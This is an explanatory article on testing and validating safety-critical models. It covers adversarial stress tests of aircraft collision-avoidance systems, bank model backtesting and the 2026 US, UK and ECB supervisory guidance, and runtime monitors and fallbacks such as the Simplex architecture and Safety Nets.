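Several failures of ACAS X occurred because it tends to alert later than TCAS II, which is also how it avoids unnecessary alerts. In one case, an aircraft was turning and climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS II gave both pilots instructions early enough for the aircraft to avoid each other, but ACAS X did not. In another, two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. TCAS II issued no instruction and they passed safely. ACAS X instructed both pilots to level off, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond, and a stronger instruction then brought the aircraft back together.

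The failures of TCAS II often involved reversed instructions. In one encounter, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude. TCAS II issued its instructions just as they crossed in altitude, then reversed them. Because of the pilots' delays, each response came too late, and the aircraft crossed three times before coming too close. ACAS X acted slightly earlier and did not reverse its first instructions.

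Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that the search turned up more failures of TCAS II. But the counts are small and depend on how easily the search finds each kind of failure. The millions of random encounters are better evidence of which system is safer on average. Engineers can use the paired search to see what they give up by replacing TCAS II.

### NASA's tests on small drones

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* (Lipkis, Lee and colleagues, presented in 2022) tested a prototype of ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones. It used a smaller failure zone of 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. It also replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns which disturbance to choose in each situation, and found that this worked significantly better than tree search.

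They also argue against relying on experts to steer random simulation towards likely failures. Independent testing is meant to uncover problems nobody foresaw, and a tester who sets up only the situations experts consider dangerous may miss them.

*Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) describes a test in which the search controlled turns, climbs and forward acceleration, and the simulated pilots obeyed advisories after one second. The trained search produced a failure 97% of the time. This figure measures how well the search had learned to cause failures, not how often ACAS sXu fails in real encounters, since real pilots do not choose their manoeuvres to defeat the system. If the manoeuvres in every failing run were a million times rarer in real flight than in the search, the real failure probability would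 be about one in a million.

Lipkis and Agogino propose using the trained search to make this conversion by importance sampling. At each step, the simulator draws from the real disturbances with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise from disturbances centred on the ones the search would choose. Including the real disturbances means the estimate can cover failures the search did not learn. It also limits the weight at each step to 1/*ε*, but the weights multiply over a run, so if *ε* is 0.1, a run of 15 steps could in principle have a weight of up to 10¹⁵.

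Lipkis and Agogino tested importance sampling on a simple runway problem with a known failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million samples, the estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Random simulation would take about 2.5 trillion runs, on average, to produce one failure. The result is impressive for such a rare event, but the problem is far simpler than a drone encounter, and the true failure probability for ACAS sXu is unknown. Lipkis and Agogino acknowledge that importance sampling can be unstable and describe later work with a different sampling method that avoids the problem.

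### How realistic the simulator has to be

A search can find only failures that the simulator allows, and it ranks them by the probabilities the tester supplied. In the ACAS X studies, the simulated pilots obeyed every advisory after a fixed delay and the sensors were perfect, so the search could not find a near collision caused by a slow pilot or a faulty altitude reading.

These omissions matter, according to *Stochastic dynamic agent-based modelling for evaluation of ACAS and DAA systems* (Stroeve, 2025), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR). Stroeve simulated four sets of 50,000 encounters in which the aircraft would come too close unless they manoeuvred. He first used perfect sensors and standard pilots, then added sensor errors and several models of pilot behaviour. Some pilots ignored advisories, and the others varied in how quickly and strongly they responded.

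Pilot behaviour was usually the largest contributor to near collisions, and its effect was much larger than the difference between TCAS II and ACAS Xa. Aircraft courses usually came second, and sensor errors contributed least. The size of the pilot effect depends on the assumptions about pilot behaviour, and Stroeve did not weight the encounters by how often they happen, so the results are not accident rates. But a test that assumes ideal pilots for both systems can miss most of the risk that remains in service.

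The effect of a pilot's behaviour can also be hard to predict. In one encounter with ACAS Xa, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically when both pilots responded normally, and 450 feet apart when one ignored the advisories. When that pilot responded slowly instead, the aircraft had a near collision. The system had reversed its first instruction just as the slow pilot began to follow it.

Stroeve found a similar problem in the way analysts usually allow for altimeter errors. They simulate each encounter without errors, then add a random error to the final vertical distance. In a real encounter, the error could have changed the advisory. In one simulation, the aircraft passed 1,376 feet apart without sensor errors, but with small errors ACAS Xa advised an already descending aircraft to descend faster, causing a near collision. The table shows how much the estimated probability of a near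 collision increases when the simulator includes altimeter errors from the start.

| Encounters | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
| Turns only | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical speed only | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

The usual shortcut underestimated the risk more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II. Stroeve suggests that the designers may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to simulations that used the shortcut, though the study does not test this explanation. Such tuning would be like reusing a test set until the model fits it. Stroeve recommends that authorities deciding whether to approve a system use different models of pilots and sensors from the ones its designers used.

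The definition of failure can also be too narrow. Stroeve simulated two drones flying at the same speed on courses that met at 45 degrees. One followed ACAS Xu's guidance for keeping well clear of other traffic. It repeatedly turned away and back but never got past the other drone. It could not continue on its route, but a search for near collisions would not count this as a failure because the two drones stayed about 1.4 kilometres apart.

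Testers could also let a search control pilot delays and sensor errors, but they would need realistic probabilities for each delay and error. If the simulator makes slow responses too rare, the search will rank the resulting collisions too low. Lee and colleagues mention random models of both pilots and sensors as future work.

### Searches on learned systems

Researchers have since applied adaptive stress testing to other vehicles. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used it on a simulated car with noisy sensors as the car approached a pedestrian crossing. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) covers its use for ships. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) applied the method to a trained neural network that keeps aircraft apart.

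A related approach trains an adversary to disturb a learned flight controller. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), the adversary altered the simulator's model of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The study compared a controller trained by reinforcement learning with an existing design by measuring how far each let the aircraft stray from its path.

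| Controller | Average maximum error, random disturbances | Average maximum error, adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 6.50 m | 8.02 m |
| Existing design | 9.90 m | 12.12 m |

The learned controller stayed closer to the path in both tests. The adversary increased the error by 23% for the learned controller and 22% for the existing one, so the learned controller was no less sensitive in relative terms. These figures measure the size of the error but, unlike adaptive stress testing, do not identify the most likely way for the aircraft to fail.

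## How banks backtest, stress and review their models

Banks learn much sooner than aircraft makers whether a model was right. They can check a model of trading losses after one day and a model of loan default after about a year. They also employ people to review models that others in the bank have built, to limit model risk, the potential for loss from decisions based on a model's output.

### A default model's path through a bank

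Suppose the bank with 100,000 car loans and a 3% default rate wants to replace its logistic regression with a collection of several hundred decision trees. The developers write down the model's purpose, which is to estimate an applicant's chance of defaulting within a year. They fit the model to past loans, test it on loans they held back, and try other inputs and settings to see how much the results depend on their choices.

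A validator who took no part in this work then reviews the design, checking whether the past borrowers resemble the applicants the bank expects and whether any input contains information the bank would not have when deciding on a loan. The validator also checks that the estimates move in sensible directions when an input changes. The regression's weights show this directly, but with the trees the validator has to change one input at a time and see how the estimates respond. Some validators also rebuild the model from its documentation, which can expose coding errors and choices that nobody wrote down.

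The bank next compares the trees with a simpler model, the old regression. On held-out loans from the development years, the trees score 0.80 and the regression 0.74 for ranking borrowers by risk, where random guessing would score 0.5. On loans from the following year, the scores are 0.76 and 0.73, so half of the trees' advantage came from patterns that did not last. The bank has to decide whether the remaining 0.03 justifies using a model that is harder to explain.

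A model can rank borrowers well and still get their default probabilities wrong, as Shoeibi and colleagues found with LendingClub loans. The validator therefore sorts the later loans into grades by predicted risk and compares predicted with actual defaults in each grade.

| Grade | Loans | Predicted rate | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
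| A | 40,000 | 0.5% | 200 | 260 | +4.3 |
| B | 25,000 | 2% | 500 | 590 | +4.1 |
| C | 20,000 | 4% | 800 | 820 | +0.7 |
| D | 10,000 | 8% | 800 | 730 | −2.6 |
| E | 5,000 | 14% | 700 | 600 | −4.1 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3% | 3,000 | 3,000 | |

If borrowers default independently, the number of defaults among *n* loans with default probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). For grade A, it is about 14, so 60 extra defaults are very unlikely to be due to chance.

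The total matches the prediction exactly, but the model exaggerates the differences between borrowers. The bank would charge too little in grades A and B and turn away some acceptable applicants in grade E. A recession cannot explain this pattern, because it would raise defaults in every grade. Shrinking the differences between the estimates by about 13% on the *z* scale of the logistic formula removes most of the error. The developers then need newer loans to test the corrected model.

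The bank might approve the corrected model with limits, for example only for car loans of up to $40,000 and only for a year. If managers later want to use it for motorcycle loans, the validator has to check whether it works for those borrowers.

After approval, the bank monitors the model. It can compare new applicants with the old ones every month, using the population stability index or a similar measure. Early missed payments give a sign of trouble before the year is over. Once the bank knows the defaults, it repeats the comparison by grade. Some lenders also accept a small random sample of applicants below their usual standard to see whether they repay. If 500 such borrowers owe $20,000 each, 12% default and the bank loses half of each defaulted loan, the sample costs $600,000 before interest.

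### Why one bad year does not prove a model wrong

Suppose that in another year, grade B has 688 defaults instead of the predicted 500. That is 8.5 standard deviations too many if borrowers default independently, but they don't. A common formula for the default rate in a given year is

Φ((Φ⁻¹(*p*) + √*ρ* · *y*) / √(1 − *ρ*))

Here *p* is the long-run default probability, *ρ* measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The state of the economy, *y*, follows a standard normal distribution, with higher values for worse years.

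With *p* at 2% and *ρ* at 5%, the default rate exceeds 2.75%, or 688 loans in 25,000, in about one year in five. A validator who assumed that loans default independently would reject many good models after a mild downturn. Comparing the prediction with the average default rate over many years, including bad ones, is a better check, but ten years of data provide only ten observations of the economy.

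Errors in *p* matter because banks with permission to use their own default models put their estimates of it into this formula to calculate how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) they need. The formula covers a year so bad that it should occur once in 1,000 years (*y* = 3.09), when the default rate in grade B would be 8.1%. If the true long-run probability is 2.75%, the rate would be 10.4%. After subtracting average losses, which banks cover separately, the bank would need about 25% more capital for these loans.

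### Backtesting a trading-loss limit

Backtesting means comparing a model's past predictions with what then happened. Its best-known use in banking is for value at risk, a daily loss that a bank's trading portfolio should exceed only rarely. At the 99% level, losses should exceed this amount on an average of one day in 100. Each such day is called an exception, and a sound model should average 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, or about a year.

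The Basel Committee, the international body that sets standards for bank supervision, sorts the results into three zones: green for 0 to 4 exceptions, yellow for 5 to 9 and red for 10 or more. The binomial formula for test failures also gives the chance of each result here. For a sound model, the chance of at most four exceptions is

Σ C(250, *i*) · 0.01^*i* · 0.99^(250 − *i*) = 0.892, summed over *i* from 0 to 4

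| Share of days on which losses really exceed the limit | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (sound model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |

Each year, about one in nine sound models falls outside the green zone by chance. A model whose limit is breached twice as often as it should be still has a 44% chance of a green result. Because a yellow result is ambiguous, the penalty rises in steps. Under the Basel Committee's latest standard for trading risk, a bank multiplies its modelled risk by 1.5 in the green zone, by 1.7 to 1.92 in the yellow zone, and by 2 in the red zone.

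More data would better separate good models from bad ones. Over 1,000 trading days, a sound model should have 10 exceptions and one that fails twice as often should have 20. If supervisors flagged any model with 15 or more, they would flag about 8% of the sound models and miss about 10% of the bad ones. But collecting 1,000 days of results takes four years, by which time the bank has probably changed its trades and the model. A newly introduced model, like the one JPMorgan adopted before its 2012 trading loss, has no record of live results.

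The count also leaves out when the exceptions occur and how large they are. If exceptions are independent, the chance that four of them will fall within five consecutive trading days at some point in the year is only about 1 in 100,000. A bank with such a cluster probably has a model that reacts too slowly when markets become volatile, but four exceptions still put it in the green zone. A bank with a single exception that wipes out several years of profit is also in the green zone.

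Analysts must also choose which profits and losses to count. A bank's actual result includes fees and the gains or losses from trades made during the day, which can hide a loss on the positions the model covered that morning. A cleaner test calculates what those positions would have gained or lost if nobody had traded.

### Stress scenarios

A stress scenario describes a possible bad period, such as two years of rising unemployment and falling house prices. A bank feeds the scenario's figures into its models to estimate its losses. Machine-learning models are particularly unreliable for this because a severe scenario usually lies outside their training data.

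A decision tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions, such as whether unemployment is above 7.5%, and gives the same estimate to every case with the same answers. Training places these thresholds within the range of the data, so if unemployment in the data runs from 4% to 8%, an applicant gets the same estimate at 10% unemployment as at 8%. Averaging hundreds of trees does not help, because they all have this limitation. In a full stress scenario, applicants' incomes and other inputs would also change, so the two estimates might differ slightly.

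Suppose the trees and the old regression both predict a 5% default rate at 8% unemployment. At 10% unemployment, the trees still predict 5%, but the regression predicts 8% if each point of unemployment adds 0.25 to *z*. On $2 billion of car loans, if the bank loses half of each defaulted loan, the predicted loss is $50 million using the trees and $80 million using the regression.

The regression may also be wrong, because it extends the pattern between 4% and 8% unemployment to higher rates. In April 2020, US unemployment reached nearly 15%, but missed payments on consumer loans fell because the government sent people money and lenders let borrowers postpone payments. Neural networks also extrapolate, but the direction can depend on a few unusual months at the edge of the data, so a network might even predict fewer defaults as unemployment rises.

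A validator can look for such problems by raising unemployment in steps while holding the other inputs fixed, then repeating the test with all the inputs moving together as they would in a recession. The validator can also train the model without the data from 2008 and 2009 and check how well it predicts those years. Monthly US data since 2000 cover more than 300 months but only three recessions, so even a good result is weak evidence of how the model will perform in the next one. Some banks therefore use trees only to rank borrowers, and use a simple formula to raise or lower the average default rate with the economy. They may also add a margin to the result based on experts' judgement.

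Supervisors also use models to stress-test banks. They estimate a bank's losses in a scenario and check whether it would have enough capital left. If the car lender has $60 million more capital than it needs, it would pass if the trees were used to estimate its losses, but not if the regression were used. US banks passed the Federal Reserve's stress tests again in June 2026, and Vigna (2026), in *Stress testing the stress tests*, wondered whether the tests were severe enough. A harsher scenario would expose a weak bank only if the models predict higher losses in it, and the trees would predict the same losses at 12% unemployment as at 10%. The Federal Reserve calculates losses with its own models, which also need validation.

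### The US guidance of April 2026

From 2011, US banks followed SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve issued with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which also supervises banks, adopted it in 2017. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on how examiners should review credit-scoring models.

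The agencies divide validation into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness** covers the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests carried out during development. For models with little theory behind them, the agencies accept that it may be more practical to measure how inputs affect the output or to compare the model with others.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares predictions with real results. It includes backtesting and the comparison of defaults by grade.
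- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

Banks should generally validate a model before they first use it. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, the agencies suggest telling the model's users about its limitations, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The same principles apply to models that a bank buys, even if the seller keeps the code secret. The agencies also want banks to consider risks that models share. For example, if a bank uses the same faulty income data to approve loans and to forecast losses, the forecast may not reveal the bad loans.

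"Effective challenge" is the agencies' term for critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. A validator who finds the errors in the table of grades but cannot delay the launch does not provide effective challenge.

The amount of work should depend on how complex the model is, how much business relies on it and what it is for. A bank may only need to list a model that matters little and watch for changes that would make it more important. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller ones with many complex models or unusual activities. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the agencies also adopted a narrower definition of a model than in 2011. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with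 no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them.

SR 26-2 is not binding, and the agencies say that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

Another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call these models "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers the trees in the car-loan example and neural networks that only predict default. If a language model reads applicants' payslips and passes their incomes to the trees, however, the guidance does not cover the language model, even though a misread payslip can change the lending decision. The agencies let each bank choose suitable controls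 for the excluded tools.

### The dispute over generative AI

Defenders of the exclusion argue that the old guidance suited language models poorly. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the change because it made room for responsible innovation. The article agrees that SR 11-7 had made banks unsure how to comply and slowed careful use of language models, but objects that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another. Its example is several agents working in sequence, where each one's mistake becomes the next one's input. SR 11-7 assumed individual models, each with a named owner and validator.

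The article also argues that calling a document guidance may not make it optional. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although regulators had issued it as guidance. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and monitor generative AI. Stanley (2026) similarly argued in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still deal with the risks.

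Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely. Some politicians want more than that. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. In October 2026, Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee had asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

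The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the April guidance, announced the agencies' plans to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models. By June, regulators had begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for its members' examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

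The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on November 4, was the most direct response to the gap. It announced a framework for examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. The title follows a recent presidential order in using "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, rather than machines that surpass people.

In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests basing controls on what could happen if a system fails, how much it can do on its own and how closely people supervise it, more than on its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This differs from the April guidance, which excludes most rule-based software and treats complexity as a source of risk.

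The framework also adapts validation to systems that can give different answers to the same question, or that a supplier updates continuously. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may adjust how often it tests such a system and how independent the testers are. It may also monitor rare events that could cause serious harm, in addition to average performance. The framework fills part of the gap by giving examiners questions to ask, but Morrison Foerster notes that it creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks.

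### British and European guidance

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority set out its approach in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. A named senior manager must take responsibility for the overall framework. The statement's definition of a model includes methods with qualitative inputs or outputs, so it can cover a language model that summarises a loan application. SR 26-2 would exclude that model because it is generative AI and because its output is not a quantitative estimate.

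The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has more detailed guidance on machine learning in its guide to the models banks use to calculate capital. The ECB (2025) describes machine-learning models as complex, hard to explain, and usually dependent on many adjustable numbers or large amounts of data. It does not count logistic regression as machine learning, so the car lender would start using machine learning, by this definition, if it switched to trees.

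Crossing it means the bank must treat machine learning as a reason to rate the model as more complex, which makes the model more likely to count as material and face stricter validation. Managers, validators and auditors need to know the techniques well enough to do their jobs. The bank also has to define what counts as a change to the model, which is difficult if the model adjusts itself to new data. According to the consultancy Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*, the ECB's June 2026 revision kept the expectations on machine learning, including that models be explainable and their complexity justified. In the car-loan example, the bank would have to argue that a gain of 0.03 in ranking justifies several hundred trees.

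| | US (SR 26-2) | UK (SS1/23) | Euro area (ECB guide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main focus | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks with permission to use their own models for capital | Large banks' models for calculating capital |
| Frequency of validation | Depends on the model | Regular, depending on the model's risk | Before first use, then every year |
| Position of validators | Independent enough to stay objective | Independent of the developers | Separate staff; in large, complex banks, a separate unit under a different senior manager |
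| Learned models | Included, except generative and agentic AI | Included | Included, with specific expectations for machine learning |

The approaches differ most on how to keep validators independent. The US agencies consider the rigour of a review more important than the validators' position in the organisation. The ECB worries that validators who work too closely with developers will not challenge them, so it specifies how banks should separate the two.

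The ECB's guide is not binding in itself either. PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026) reports that departing from an ECB guide should not, on its own, lead to a supervisory reaction. But EU law sets requirements for capital models, and a bank needs the ECB's permission to use one. The ECB can attach conditions to that permission and withdraw it if the bank does not meet them. A US bank does not need similar permission for an ordinary model that approves car loans.

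### What the ECB found when it inspected banks' models

The best public evidence on how well banks review their models comes from the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (TRIM, 2021). Different banks' models had been producing different capital requirements for similar risks, and supervisors wanted to know whether the differences were justified. Starting in 2016, they carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. They reviewed nearly all the models for trading risk and for the risk that a trading partner defaults, but only the most important models for loans.

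The inspectors recorded more than 5,800 deficiencies and rated about 30% of them severe. The table shows how often an investigation found at least one severe deficiency of each kind.

| What the inspectors reviewed | Investigations with a severe deficiency |
|---|---|
| Default probability, loans to households and small firms | 67% |
| Share of a loan lost after default, same borrowers | 95% |
| Default probability and loss after default, mainly larger companies and banks | 96% |
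| Value-at-risk methods | About 60% |
| Validation and governance of models for trading partners' defaults | 60% |

For loans to households and small firms, more than 70% of the investigations found no severe problem with how banks calculated past default rates. The inspectors more often criticised models that separated good borrowers from bad ones poorly, and estimates that did not properly reflect long-run default rates. In the car-loan example, the ranking test checks for the first of these problems and the comparison by grade checks for the second.

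Larger companies default so rarely that banks have few cases to learn from, and some banks used data from borrowers who were not representative. For trading risk, backtesting was among the areas with the most deficiencies. In a separate review of how banks manage models in general, many of the problems concerned the internal validators.

The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, but 74% of its 253 resulting decisions included at least one limitation, such as a higher value for one of the model's estimates or a ban on using the model for certain loans. Banks had to correct the problems by set deadlines, and the limitations remained until the ECB confirmed they had done so.

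These limitations, together with changes to models that the ECB approved during the review, raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the total covered by the inspected models. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, scaled by risk, and a bank must hold capital equal to at least a set percentage of them. The ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets fell by 0.71 percentage points on average, so a bank that had reported 15% would report about 14.3%, even if it had lost no money. Models of trading risk accounted for only about €11 billion of the increase, according to *ECB's Trim found 900 flaws with 31 banks' market risk models*.

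The number of deficiencies overstates how badly the models predicted, because it counts departures from the rules rather than prediction errors. The ECB attributes some of the deficiencies to unclear requirements and to national supervisors who had interpreted the rules differently. The increase in risk-weighted assets is also an imperfect measure, since supervisors deliberately chose cautious limitations where they had doubts. Still, supervisors had already approved these models, and banks were using them to calculate their capital. Earlier reviews had left so many problems for outside inspectors to find that most of the ECB's decisions restricted a model's use or changed its results.

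## Monitors and fallbacks for errors that testing misses

Some errors remain after testing, proof and review, so designers also try to limit the harm a wrong output can do. A runtime monitor watches a model in use and triggers a fallback when the model may be wrong. For the runway network, the fallback might be a go-around, in which the pilots abandon the landing and climb away. For a loan model, a member of staff might decide the application instead.

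### How a simple component takes over

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed a general form of this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture. It adds four parts to the complex model:

1. Trusted inputs, such as sensor readings that do not pass through the model.
2. A monitor that checks whether the model's next action could break a safety limit.
3. A switch that either passes on the model's action or gives control to the fallback.
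4. A fallback simple enough for engineers to prove that it is safe within a stated range of conditions.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback need not do everything the model does. For example, a go-around doesn't require finding the runway. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. The 777's main flight controller is complex, and a second controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

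With this arrangement, engineers need the strongest evidence for the monitor rather than for the complex function. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) explains that designers can build a simple monitor to assurance level A and the complex function to level C. This suits functions the aircraft can do without, because the monitor prevents wrong outputs by disabling the function. Fenn and colleagues also warn that a simple check, such as whether an output lies in a plausible range, may not be enough to show that the output is safe. A more elaborate monitor catches more errors but is harder to verify.

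The monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose a car needs 4 seconds to stop and the monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds. Each check may take until the next reading to finish, so the following check's result can arrive up to 0.2 seconds after the first reading. Each check therefore has to cover the next 4.2 seconds. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) prove in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* that a monitor with this margin gives its warning in time if every check finishes before the next reading. The check must cover everywhere the system could go during the whole period, so a slower fallback tends to mean more false alarms.

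Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe a monitor for self-driving cars that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A conventional program is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres. The program will then detect any obstacle at least 1 metre high within 80 metres. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 63 miles per hour, ignoring the reaction time. For obstacles half a metre high, the distance falls to 30 metres and the safe speed to about 39 miles per hour.

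In the original design, the monitor stops the car whenever the model misses an obstacle that matters. Bansal and colleagues, including Sha, found this too cautious. In their version, the monitor first sends the violated limit back to the model, which proposes another action. The car stops only if the new action also fails the check.

A provably safe fallback can itself be hard to build, as *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an alternative in which the system keeps the most recent plan that passed its checks and returns to it when a new plan fails. Engineers then don't have to prove anything about the program that makes the plans.

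### Missed errors and false alarms

Suppose the runway network makes a serious error on 100 of 100,000 approaches. A monitor gives each approach a warning score and triggers a go-around if the score is above a threshold. Scores for correct and wrong outputs are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the average for wrong outputs is three standard deviations higher. Suppose also that one in 100 missed errors causes an accident, as does one in 50,000 go-arounds. The table gives the threshold in standard deviations above the average score for correct outputs.

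| Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 2 | 15,850 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 84 | 16 | 2,273 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 135 | 0.50 |

The lowest threshold catches the most errors but isn't the safest, because it causes thousands of unnecessary go-arounds and each carries a small risk. Even at the highest threshold, nearly three-quarters of the alarms are false, since correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 999 to 1. Pilots may also start to ignore a monitor whose alarms are usually false.

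Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers need a monitor that separates good outputs from bad ones more clearly. If the averages were four standard deviations apart, the middle threshold would miss 2 errors instead of 16, without changing the number of false alarms.

### Why the monitor and the model can fail together

Suppose the network fails on 1 approach in 1,000 and a second network, acting as the monitor, misses 1% of those failures in tests. The combination appears to fail once in 100,000 approaches. But engineers trained and tested both networks on the same images, which included no snow-covered runways, so the tests could not show how well the monitor works in snow. If half of the first network's failures in service occur in snow, and the monitor misses 90% of those, it misses 45.5% of all failures and the combination fails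 about once in 2,200 approaches.

Nuclear engineers have a similar concern about identical copies of a program, because they all contain the same faults. According to *GURU* (2026), their established defence is to use different designs. Bansal and colleagues likewise recommend different algorithms or sensors to reduce shared failures. Lidar doesn't depend on the colours and textures a camera network learned in training, although heavy snow could still affect both. Separate designs can still share failures, as the experiment with 27 versions of one program showed, so testers also need to try the monitor in conditions that are new to both components.

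### Safety Nets

For collision avoidance, engineers can find many of a network's errors before flight, because they have a table of correct answers. The German Aerospace Center's Safety Nets use this in four steps:

1. Train the network to reproduce the advisory at every grid point in the table.
2. Run the network on every grid point and compare its answers with the table.
3. Store the correct advisory for each point the network gets wrong in a small second table.
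4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest grid point and look in the small table first. Run the network only if the point is not there.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for HCAS and for VCAS, a similar open-source prototype that tells pilots to climb or descend. A MiB is about a million bytes.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points for each network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
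| Share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the small table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system gives the table's advisory at every grid point, and a worse network only makes the second table larger. In VCAS, the networks get about 814,000 points wrong, and storing the corrections takes almost all the memory. Both systems answer in less than 50 microseconds on a workstation processor, while ACAS X needs one advisory per second.

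Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4,096 MiB or more needed for an ACAS X table, which covers a much larger grid. By that comparison, the Safety Nets are about 860 times smaller for HCAS and 18 times smaller for VCAS. On the study's own grids, a plain table with one byte per advisory would need only about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets use. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB. For HCAS, the networks alone would still be larger than the plain table. The study therefore shows that the corrections work, but not that a Safety Net would save memory on a full ACAS X grid.

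### Inputs between the grid points

HCAS has a grid point for every 9 degrees of bearing, so rounding can change the other aircraft's recorded bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 21,000 feet, that is a sideways error of about 1,650 feet, more than three times the 500 feet that counts as a near collision.

The original tables avoid this jump by interpolating, or blending the scores of neighbouring points. Suppose the scores at two neighbouring bearings are as follows:

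| Bearing | Score for left | Score for right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 10 | 8 |
| 9 degrees | 2 | 9 |

At 3.6 degrees, 40% of the way between grid points, interpolation gives 6.8 for left and 8.4 for right, so the original system would turn right. The Safety Net rounds to 0 degrees and turns left, which matches the table's advisory at that grid point but is the opposite of what the original system would do. Without the rounding, the network might give either answer.

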